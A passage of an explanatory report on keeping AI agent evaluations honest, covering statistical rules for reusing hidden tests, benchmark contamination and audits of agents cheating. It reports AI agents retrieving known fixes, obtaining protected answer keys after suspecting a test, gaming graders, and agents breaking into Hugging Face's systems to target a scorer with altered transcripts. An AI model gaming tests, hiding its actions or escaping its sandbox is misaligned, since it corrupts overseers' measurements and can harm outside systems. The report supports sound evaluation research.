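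ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models. Another model repeatedly edited their prompts, and each edit was scored on the same 40 maths questions. When no large improvement was available, a loop that kept every edit with a higher score adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. A separate audit classed 72% to 100% of these as false improvements. PACE adopted fewer than one edit per run. An ordinary paired test did about equally well, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test at all, and PACE's betting method mainly saved computation. The audit used only 120 questions, so it probably classed some edits with small real benefits as false improvements.

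PACE can miss real improvements no matter how large the test is. With these bets, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the systems differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better than the current system, but PACE will usually reject it.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of any false promotion in the whole run. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. Their version replaces the proof with a statistical test. One way to set the allowance for the k-th test is

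0.05 / [k(k + 1)],

which gives 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on. These allowances add up to 0.05 however long the run lasts, so the evaluator doesn't have to plan the number of tests in advance, as it would with Bonferroni.

The guarantee requires valid new evidence for each candidate, usually from a fresh sample. In a demonstration with an image classifier, Wu and colleagues drew 25,000 images at random for each test from the same pool of about 50,000. They accepted a change that gained 11.9 points and rejected one that had gained 0.4 points on the development set but nothing in the test. Sampling again from one pool is valid, but the guarantee then covers only accuracy on that pool, so a candidate that had memorised the pool would pass.

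The stricter control isn't always better. In simulations, Wu and colleagues compared their method, which uses this control, with a separate 5% test for each candidate. At least one false promotion occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with their method and in 3.4% to 4.0% with separate tests. But nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and it produced worse final systems in all four settings because it rejected more real improvements.

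### REUSE

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to control false promotions over a whole run without needing fresh tasks. The improver can use the development set without restriction, but it learns nothing from the hidden test except which candidate, if any, the evaluator promoted.

In each round, the evaluator runs the current system and all the candidates on the whole hidden test. For each candidate, it counts the tasks that only the candidate passes (wins) and the tasks that only the current system passes (losses). A paired sign test gives the p-value, which is the probability that a fair coin would produce at least that many wins in as many flips as there are wins and losses combined. If several candidates have a p-value below the allowance, the evaluator promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

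The allowance accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. Suppose a run with K candidates per round is in round t and has had p promotions. The promotions could have happened in C(t − 1, p) combinations of rounds, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) · K^p possible histories.

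For any one of these histories, the improver's next candidates don't depend on the hidden test in any other way. A sign test on them is therefore valid, just as it would be for candidates fixed in advance. The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which history will occur, so it divides the allowance among them all, and among the K candidates that follow each one:

δ = α · w_t · v_p / [C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)].

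Here α is the accepted chance of any error in the whole run. The weights w_t = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v_p = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] spread α over all possible rounds and numbers of promotions.

With α = 0.05, t = 10, p = 2 and K = 4, the weights are 1/110 and 1/12. There are 36 ways to place the two promotions in nine rounds, and K³ is 64, so

δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 64) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

REUSE spends half of this on the sign test and the other half on a lower bound for the size of the improvement. If the candidate and the current system differ on 200 tasks, these are the numbers of wins that a candidate would need:

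| Rule | Largest p-value allowed | Wins needed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A single test at 5% | 0.05 | 113 |
| Bonferroni, four candidates in each of 200 rounds | 0.00006 | 128 |
| REUSE, round 10 after two promotions | 0.000000008 | 140 |

On a hidden test of 2,000 tasks, 140 wins and 60 losses are a measured gain of 4 points. The requirement is much harder to meet on smaller tests. In the earlier example with 500 tasks, the new system alone passed 60 and the old one alone passed 30, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. REUSE would promote the new system if it were the only candidate in the first round, when the sign test's allowance is 0.00625. In round 10 of the example above, the new system would have to win 72 of the 90 tasks that only one system passed, a gain of 10.8 points. Many benchmarks for AI agents have 500 tasks or fewer, so REUSE would reject most ordinary improvements on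 them after a few promotions.

An evaluator could avoid these calculations by splitting the hidden test into parts and using each part once, but candidates would then need larger measured gains than under REUSE, especially in a long search. Suppose there are 2,000 tasks, one candidate per round, and systems that differ on 10% of tasks. With four rounds, each part has 500 tasks, and a candidate needs a measured gain of 3.6 points if the 5% is divided equally among the rounds. REUSE requires 2.8 points in the fourth round, even after three promotions. With 20 rounds, each part has only 100 tasks, and a candidate needs a gain of 10 points, compared with about 4 points under REUSE in the last round after three promotions.

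Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of similar rules can't avoid requiring more evidence after each promotion. Their proof constructs an improver that sees only promotion decisions and proposes candidates combining a tiny real improvement with a random quirk. The quirks don't affect true performance, but some happen to raise scores on the hidden tasks, and the evaluator promotes candidates that have them. After enough promotions, the improver combines those quirks in a candidate with no real improvement. That candidate scores well enough to be falsely promoted unless the required evidence has increased in step with the number of promotions.

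An ordinary improver is unlikely to do this deliberately. The proof also uses scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't strictly apply to pass/fail tests. But it shows that returning only promotion decisions isn't enough protection.

### REUSE on Covertype

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from measurements such as elevation and soil type. The improver was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each run lasted 200 rounds. For each rule, they did 30 runs with a hidden test of 2,000 examples and 30 with a hidden test of 10,000. They measured true gains on another 50,000 examples that played no part in the search, and counted a promotion as false if accuracy on those examples didn't rise.

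Best-of-K promotes whichever candidate has the largest positive gain on the hidden test. The table also includes a Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible tests and a version of PACE that uses a fixed number of examples. Gains and optimism gaps are in points.

| Hidden test | Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True final gain | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Best-of-K | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
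| 2,000 | PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | Best-of-K | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | PACE-style | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | Bonferroni | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | REUSE | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 | 0.06 |

With the smaller test, almost one in five of best-of-K's promotions was false, but its final systems were as good as REUSE's. No single promotion lowered accuracy by more than 0.89 points, and other promotions more than made up for the losses. The hidden test exaggerated a true gain of 7.04 points by only 0.43 points (the optimism gap), or about 6%, even though the improver had seen scores for 200 rounds. This fits the evidence from image recognition and Kaggle that ordinary reuse causes mild overfitting.

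I think the results support using REUSE when every promotion matters, such as when each new version goes straight to users. They give little reason to use it when only the final system matters. In that case, an evaluator could run best-of-K and check the winner once on fresh tasks.

Most of REUSE's large lead over Bonferroni with 2,000 examples probably came from screening and infrequent testing. REUSE screened candidates on the 20,000 development examples before testing them, and in ten further runs with the same settings it used the hidden test only about four times per run. The Bonferroni version tested every candidate on the hidden test. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that used the hidden test in every round, it made only 1.0 promotions per run, fewer than Bonferroni's 1.3. A fairer comparison would give Bonferroni the same screening.

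Another experiment shows that the hidden test can prevent false promotions when screening is poor. To weaken screening, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and lowered the standard for submitting a candidate. Over ten runs with a hidden test of 10,000 examples, REUSE made 47 promotions, none of them false, and rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no better than the current system. When they promoted every submitted candidate without testing it, six promotions were false.

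REUSE could certify much less than the true improvement. It adds up the lower bounds for each promotion, and with 2,000 examples this total averaged only 0.92 points. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one gave a better lower bound of 3.10 points, still less than half the true gain. With 10,000 examples, the direct bound rose to 5.33 points, compared with a true gain of 7.19.

It's hard to know how far these results apply to more capable AI agents. The 7B model could only choose between two types of classifier and adjust a few settings, so it had little room to fit the quirks of the hidden test. An agent that writes its own code has much more freedom, so best-of-K could overfit more. Agent benchmarks also usually have far fewer tasks, so REUSE would promote less often.

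### When the guarantee fails

REUSE's guarantee fails if the improver or the starting system already has information about the hidden test. Suppose the underlying model saw the test items in training, and a candidate's new prompt helps the model recall the answers better. The candidate will win many tasks and lose few, so it could pass even a very strict sign test. Reducing the allowance can't fix this, because the rule corrects only for information that reaches the improver through promotion decisions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method.

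The problem can also arise when an evaluator reuses the hidden test for a second project. If that project starts from the system that won the first one, the system already reflects the earlier promotion decisions. So the evaluator can't restart at round 1 with a new 5% allowance, and has to keep counting rounds and promotions from where the first project stopped.

The hidden tasks must also be independent samples from the population the claim is about. The sign test counts 140 wins as 140 separate pieces of evidence. If 50 of them depend on one fact about a single software project, the evidence is much weaker than the p-value indicates.

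Finally, the improver must not learn anything else about the results. An error message, a difference in running time or a colleague who mentions a score would give it information that the formula doesn't count. The guarantee also depends on keeping the test files and evaluation logs where the improver can't read them.

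## Answers an agent finds while it is being tested

An agent that can browse the web or read files may pass a task by finding someone else's solution during the test, which is called solution contamination. The statistical rules for reusing a hidden test don't account for this, because they count every pass as evidence of ability.

Solution contamination can affect even tasks written after a model finished training, and it also distorts comparisons between models. A newer model is often better at searching, so it may find existing solutions that its predecessor missed, and its higher score will look like an improved ability to solve the tasks.

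### Answers on the open web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2025) reports tests of three Perplexity search agents on GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2,500 difficult questions written by experts). The researchers recorded every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any of those pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions. The official HLE and GPQA files on Hugging Face had access restrictions, but other users had uploaded open copies.

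In some of the logs, the agent worked out an answer, saw a different one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer instead. The agents also scored higher on flagged HLE questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the copies raised scores.

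The effect on the whole benchmark was small because the copies affected only one question in thirty. If the drop on those questions was 15 percentage points, the copies added about half a point to the overall HLE scores. The true effect could be larger, since Han and colleagues looked for copies on only one website and recognised them by their web addresses.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. They had a judge model decide whether each page the agent retrieved gave away the answer.

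| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

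The agent used the answers it found. On MedMCQA, 19% of its provisional answers were correct just before it opened a page containing the answer, and 79% were correct one step later. Pages that contained only the question, or search results that merely pointed to a benchmark, did not reliably help.

Most of the benefit of search did not come from finding answers, though. Search added 12 points on MedXpertQA, and the answers the judge detected can account for at most one point. Even on MedMCQA, where the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions, its score would fall only from 87.3% to about 85% without those questions.

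Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4%, with the maximum on HLE. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on the 77 where no search result pointed to a benchmark. But the agent found answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and with only 77 questions in the smaller group, the rest of the difference could easily be chance.

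Google's Gemini Deep Research found answers far more often, but they made little difference to its score. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, the agent visited pages with both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Discarding every exposed question would remove most of the test to correct a difference of two questions.

### Answers left in the test environment

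An agent can find a solution without searching the web if the solution is already on the computer where it works. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, used a language model to search the transcripts of its own past evaluations for cases like this, and people checked each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent has to extract a secret string from a vulnerable system, CAISI found that someone had accidentally left one of the strings in a configuration file, where agents found it. In four other runs, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's older o3, the agent used a published walkthrough of the challenge.

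The best-known case involves SWE-bench Verified. Its makers had set each project's files back to a date before the official fix, but the project's history, which records every change to the code, still contained later changes and could include the fix. NIST credits users of the benchmark with finding that agents were reading this history. In CAISI's logs, Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes but never at the official fix for its own task. OpenAI's o3 twice read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair.

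Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off network access when it runs the benchmark, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of evaluators that skip these steps. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended for a time as the replacement, originally had the same flaw, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

#### Why estimates of cheating differ so much

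CAISI found only a handful of successful cases, but a later audit of Cybench found far more. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 of the challenges and, in *Every Model Cheats*, classed 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) as involving cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks overall but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating.

The difference arises because Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models, gave them web search tools, and counted any pass in which the agent had tried to cheat, even if the attempt didn't supply the answer.

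This last choice makes the cheating rate a poor measure of how much cheating inflated the scores. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them cleanly, which Kouremetis and colleagues call a fivefold inflation. But when they added an instruction not to cheat, GPT-5.4 passed nine tasks cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes to 20. The models could evidently solve many of the tasks they had cheated on.

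Among the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, the clean pass rate was 27% without the instruction and 36% with it. The total pass rate without the instruction was 42%. If the audit caught most of the cheating, the inflation was probably closer to 6 points (42 minus 36) than to 15 (42 minus 27).

### Retrieved fixes in coding benchmarks

A leak of this kind can produce a sudden, large gain. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe one at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. During a reinforcement learning run, its Laguna M.1 model gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models.

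Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected a fault. They found that the test environments still contained the projects' later history and that the agent was searching it for the fixes. Reinforcement learning probably encouraged this, because copying the official fix is a reliable way to pass the tests.

After the team removed the later history, the agent looked for the fixes online instead. Blocking GitHub, which hosts most of the projects, worked on this family of benchmarks, but the agent still tried other sites. Adams and colleagues also found the history problem in three other coding benchmarks. They don't say what the model scored after the repairs, so we can't tell how much of the 20% was real.

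In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the AI coding tool company Cursor, examined Claude Opus 4.8's performance on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts and concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Jain reran the benchmark with the project history sealed and internet access restricted, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

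Tasks solved with retrieved fixes made up about 55 of the original 87.1 points, but taking the fixes away lowered the score by only 14.1 points. So Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

The effect on a claim of progress is clearest on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. These are scores at each model's maximum effort setting:

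| | Ordinary setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Gain | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

About 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared. Nearly all the inflation was in the newer model's score, so it didn't cancel out.

The restrictions may also have removed documentation that an agent could use legitimately, so some of the drop may not be due to leakage. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that this effect was small, although Opus 4.8 may make better use of documentation. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

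Jain concludes that this behaviour is far more common in newer models. The results support this conclusion for the Claude models but not for the OpenAI models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points at its highest listed setting and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

### Deliberate search for the answers

An agent may come across a benchmark answer while researching a question, or it may go looking for the answer key. Anthropic saw both when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, published in March 2026, the answers to 11 questions came from benchmark materials. Most of these were ordinary leaks in papers and blog posts. In two cases, the model suspected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and obtained the protected answers. The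 Decoder reports that the model ended up with the answers to all 1,266 questions.

This barely affected the score. When Anthropic reran the 11 questions with the leaks removed, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. The case matters more as a warning about tests that depend on nobody finding a public but protected answer key. Anthropic expects searches for such keys to become more feasible as models get better at reasoning, programming and long investigations.

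#### CheatBench

Researchers can plant answers in a test to find out how often agents will look at them. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, defines cheating as an attempt to violate the expectation of honest work that an assignment sets up. In one task, the agent enters a contest to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The image file's metadata points to another file with coordinates. Opening that file counts as cheating, even if the agent never uses what it reads, but noticing the pointer does not.

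The benchmark has ten equally weighted categories, including mathematics, creative writing and board games. The sycophancy score measures how far an agent's estimates shift towards the user's opinion. Each of the other nine scores is the share of tasks or runs in which the agent tried to cheat. The software engineering category is the closest to the SWE-bench problem because its tasks use repositories whose history contains the fix.

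| Agent | All categories | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

A model's overall cheating rate is a poor predictor of its rate on any particular benchmark. GPT-6 Sol cheated in most categories but never looked for the fix in the software tasks, while Muse Spark 1.3 had a much lower overall rate but looked for the fix in half of those tasks. Many categories have only about 20 tasks, so small differences mean little.

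The cheating rates are also probably higher than they would be on a sound benchmark, because several tasks can't be passed honestly. The checker for a jigsaw task accepts only a planted number of pieces, not the true one. The photograph task scores answers against random coordinates, and the protein design task accepts only sequences from a planted file. An honest agent keeps failing these tasks while a way to pass by cheating is available. The tasks are a reasonable test of what agents do under pressure, but they don't measure how often agents cheat when honest work can succeed.

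Phan and colleagues wanted the tasks to look possible, because an agent given an obviously impossible task may decide the assignment is broken. They showed how much this matters using another researcher's chess test, which originally asked the agent to beat the best chess programs. No agent can do that through its own play. When the team changed one sentence so that the test was about playing "with other players", the share of games in which the agent secretly consulted a chess engine fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1.

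On a matched set of tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models and were less likely to act on those they found. This fits Jain's results for Claude. But Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than most of the models in the table and has by far the lowest rate, so more capable models don't inevitably cheat more.

Reward gaming can have consequences beyond the score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation with reduced safeguards, and investigators identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

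### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator who finds cheating must still decide how to score it. On some tests, that decision affects the result more than the model's honest work does. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests new AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

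METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task didn't allow. This definition covers solution contamination, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, but also some grader gaming. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent setup.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
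|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose that, without cheating, a model passes 70% of tasks that take people four hours and 40% of tasks that take them 16 hours. It passes another 25% of the 16-hour tasks by cheating and fails the other 35%. Its pass rate on the 16-hour tasks is then 40% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if we discard the runs with cheating, and 65% if cheating counts as success.

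To estimate the time horizon, we draw a straight line through the pass rates at four and 16 hours, with time on a logarithmic scale, and see where it reaches 50%. The three estimates are about 10 hours, 21 hours and 1,000 hours. In the last two cases, the model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, so the line reaches 50% only beyond the data, where a small change in slope greatly changes the estimate. METR fits a curve to many more tasks but faces the same difficulty, and it considers 270 hours far outside the range that its tasks can measure.

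Counting the runs as failures assumes the model would have failed all of them if it hadn't cheated, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed all of them. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

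The reruns on other benchmarks suggest that the first assumption is too harsh. Opus 4.6 still got eight of its 11 leaked BrowseComp questions right, and Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the coding tasks for which it had retrieved the fix. But models do well on those benchmarks overall, and they may not solve the same share of METR's longest tasks. Rerunning the affected tasks after closing the leak would measure how many the model can solve on its own.

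The size of the claimed gain depends heavily on this choice. GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours, according to Transformer, and more than 20 times better at 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That judgment makes the highest figure very hard to believe but leaves a wide range of possible gains.

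### When looking something up is legitimate

People look things up when they work, and a test that forbids it may measure an ability that nobody needs. Under NIST's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, so whether a search counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure.

Kouremetis and colleagues let agents read documentation and research general techniques, such as a known way to attack a type of encryption, but counted searching for the solution to the specific challenge as cheating. Adams and colleagues describe a case from Terminal-Bench that is harder to judge. The agent had to reconstruct a program that draws realistic images, and it found the code of a well-known small program that had inspired the task but was not its solution. They decline to call this cheating, because recognising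 that a problem resembles one already solved is an important skill for a software engineer.

Whether an agent should look up an existing answer depends on the purpose of the task. If a company's software breaks because of a bug in a public library that the library's programmers have already fixed, a good agent should find their fix. The ordinary SWE-bench Pro score for Opus 4.8 may be a fair measure of that kind of usefulness, but not of the ability to repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Phan and colleagues similarly argue that consulting an existing proof helps a user who just wants a theorem proved, but would be cheating in a job interview.

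The agent may not know whether it is breaking the rules. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat on its evaluations, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules, but the score is just as misleading if they did.

A useful test of whether a source is legitimate is to ask if it would exist were the task new. Documentation for a library would, but a published fix for the bug wouldn't. Han and colleagues tried something close to this by limiting the search agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. On HLE and SimpleQA, the agents did worse than with unrestricted search but much better than with no search. This suggests most of the benefit of search on these benchmarks was legitimate. Some of the lost points may also have been legitimate, since the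 filter removed useful new pages along with leaked answers.

The right cutoff date depends on where the tasks come from. The benchmark's release date would be far too late for SWE-bench, because the fixes were public before the benchmark existed. Epoch AI instead uses the date of each task's original bug report. Medical questions can be harder to separate from their sources. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search mainly curated sources, found no leaked answers in Wang and colleagues' MedQA sample. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from published medical articles, the leakage rate was 78%. A doctor with the same question would want the agent to find the source article, and no date filter can distinguish that from finding the answer key.

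## Sealing, auditing and reporting an evaluation

An evaluator who tests a self-improving agent has to block several routes to the answers at once, because blocking one can lead the agent to try another. When Poolside removed the later project history from its coding tests, its agent started looking for the fixes online. A sound protocol starts earlier, when the evaluator decides how to divide the tasks and who may see each part.

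Suppose the evaluator has 1,600 bug-fixing tasks. They could give the improver 600 for development, keep 500 as a hidden test for promotion decisions, and give the other 500 to an outside tester. If the claim is about fixing bugs in unfamiliar software, all the tasks from one project should go into the same set. Otherwise the improver could learn how a project works from the development tasks and use that knowledge on the hidden ones.

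### Who may see what

A trace in this table is the record of what an agent did during a task, including its commands and the pages it opened.

| Material | Improver | Agent during a run | Evaluator | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development prompts, answers, traces and scores | Yes | Only what the improver saved in the agent | Yes | No |
| Hidden test prompts | No | One task at a time | Yes | No |
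| Hidden test answers and scoring code | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden test traces | No | Its own, until the task ends | Yes | For audits |
| Hidden test scores | Promotion decisions only | No | Yes | For audits |
| Final test prompts | No | One task at a time | No | Yes |
| Final test answers and traces | No | Its own trace, until the task ends | No | Yes |
| Final score | After publication | No | After publication | Yes |

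The table adapts one from *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents learn from experience. The benchmark has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks in web research, algorithms, software engineering and office work. A learning method turns its experience on the training tasks into notes, skills or a better prompt before it sees any test task. The rows for hidden scores and the final test are additions, because *EvoAgentBench* doesn't cover promotion decisions or outside testers.

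Giving a method access to extra information can change what its result means. Gao and colleagues tested a reference method that could see a label for each test task indicating the kind of procedure required. It raised average scores by 5.8 to 10.5 points on three models, while the changes from three automatic methods ranged from −2.4 to +5.7. The reference method's skills came only from training tasks, but a language model had read the test answers in the process that produced the labels. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the method as a diagnostic tool, not as one that could be deployed in practice.

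An access table also lists only what the evaluator provides, and the agent may be able to reach more. For the web research tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced open web search with a fixed collection of documents. In the other three fields, they left the agents' default tools on, including web search. The software tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes are public, so an agent could have looked them up. A learned skill that made the agent better at searching might have raised its score without making it better at fixing bugs.

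Restrictions need to apply to people as well as files. An engineer who reads hidden test traces and then edits the agent's prompt will pass information about the tests to the agent, however well the evaluator has locked the files.

### Looking for leaks before the run

The evaluator should next check that the improver's starting files don't already contain the answers. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, describe a fairly thorough version of this check. They had Claude Opus 5 improve programs for six tasks, such as packing circles into a square, over 15 sessions per run. Three scripts scanned the starting files for:

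- identifiers of held-out test cases
- names of methods that had won on the task before
- tuned parameter values
- text or code from which the agent could reconstruct the held-out cases
- high-precision numbers copied from answer keys.

They kept the held-out cases outside the agent's workspace and scored its programs on them only after the run had ended, so the agent got no feedback from these cases. Their main result was the score of the last program in each run, which avoids the bias of picking the best of 15.

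The scripts couldn't check what the model had learned in training. One task comes from a 2024 programming contest whose winner published an account of the solution, and Claude Opus 5 may have been trained on it. That matters little for the paper's main question, which is how different instructions affect the same model, but it matters more when Liang and colleagues compare their best programs with the human winner's. The agent could also search the web, although the logs of the main runs contain no searches.

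If a judge model does the scoring, the evaluator has to check how its makers built it. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained a judge that decides whether an agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. They identified three points where information from the judge's own test benchmarks could have leaked into it:

1. **Training data.** They used no task goals that appear in the benchmarks. This rules out exact reuse but not a similar task on the same website.
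2. **Prompt search.** An AI agent repeatedly revised the judge's prompts. They scored the revisions against about 20 human-labelled examples and about 1,000 progress descriptions written by another model, and never against benchmark answers.
3. **Score conversion.** A small statistical model turns the judge's seven ratings into a pass or fail. They fitted this model on the same three benchmarks that they used to report accuracy.

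They measured the third leak but didn't close it. They refitted the statistical model five times, each time leaving out a fifth of the examples and testing it only on those. The F1 score, which combines missed successes and false alarms, fell by 0.7 and 0.5 points on two benchmarks and rose by 1.6 on the other. This is good evidence that the leak had little effect. A harder test, fitting on one benchmark and testing on another, lowered F1 by up to 4.1 points, but some of that drop probably came from differences between the benchmarks.

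### What each control stops and misses

#### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique series of random characters that a benchmark's makers put in every test file so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. It can also help show whether a model has seen the files. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal characters, a model given the first half has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of guessing the rest. A model that completes it correctly must have seen the string, though possibly on a page that quotes it without any test items.

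Canary strings work only if developers choose to filter for them. They also get lost when someone copies a question into a forum post or rewords it, and they don't stop an agent from reading the file during a test.

#### Contamination-resistant datasets

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. Benchmark makers would release the numbers that a chosen "anchor" model computes while processing a question, instead of the question's text. These numbers are the keys and values that the model's attention layers store for each token, plus the last token's state just before the final layer. The anchor model can generate an answer from them, but ordinary training needs the original text. Researchers testing a different model would first convert the numbers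 into that model's format. Al-Lawati and colleagues think this is feasible because different models tend to develop similar internal representations.

The proposal has a serious weakness if the anchor model's weights are public. In a standard model of this kind, the values stored at the first layer depend only on the token at each position. Anyone with the weights could compute these values for every token in the vocabulary, match them to the stored ones and recover the question word for word. The makers can't leave out the first layer, because the model needs it to write more than one token of its answer. The format also suits single questions much better than agent tasks, which need files and working software.

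#### Cleaned environments

Cleaning removes answers from the computer where the agent works. In the audit of Cybench security challenges by Kouremetis and colleagues, the signs of cheating included reading secret strings from files, extracting them from system settings, querying the cloud server's metadata and opening files named `solution.sh`. Before the run, an evaluator can check these places, search for the exact answer and delete any project history from after the task was set. The search can still miss an answer in a compressed file or in a newer copy of a software library that already includes the fix.

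#### Network restrictions

Cutting off network access stops an agent from looking up answers online, but it also removes documentation that a programmer would normally use. A fixed collection of approved pages is a good compromise when the evaluator can check them for answers.

Isolation can also fail, as it did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first disclosed that its agents had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the agents were targeting the scorer. The investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered. The evaluator therefore needs a record of network traffic from a system the agent can't reach, which can reveal a breach but not prevent one.

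#### New and generated tasks

Using tasks written after a model's training cutoff prevents direct contamination but not derivative or distributional contamination. New tasks also make it harder to follow progress over time, because a higher score could mean that the tasks are easier rather than that the models are more capable. Running some older models on the new tasks can separate these two explanations.

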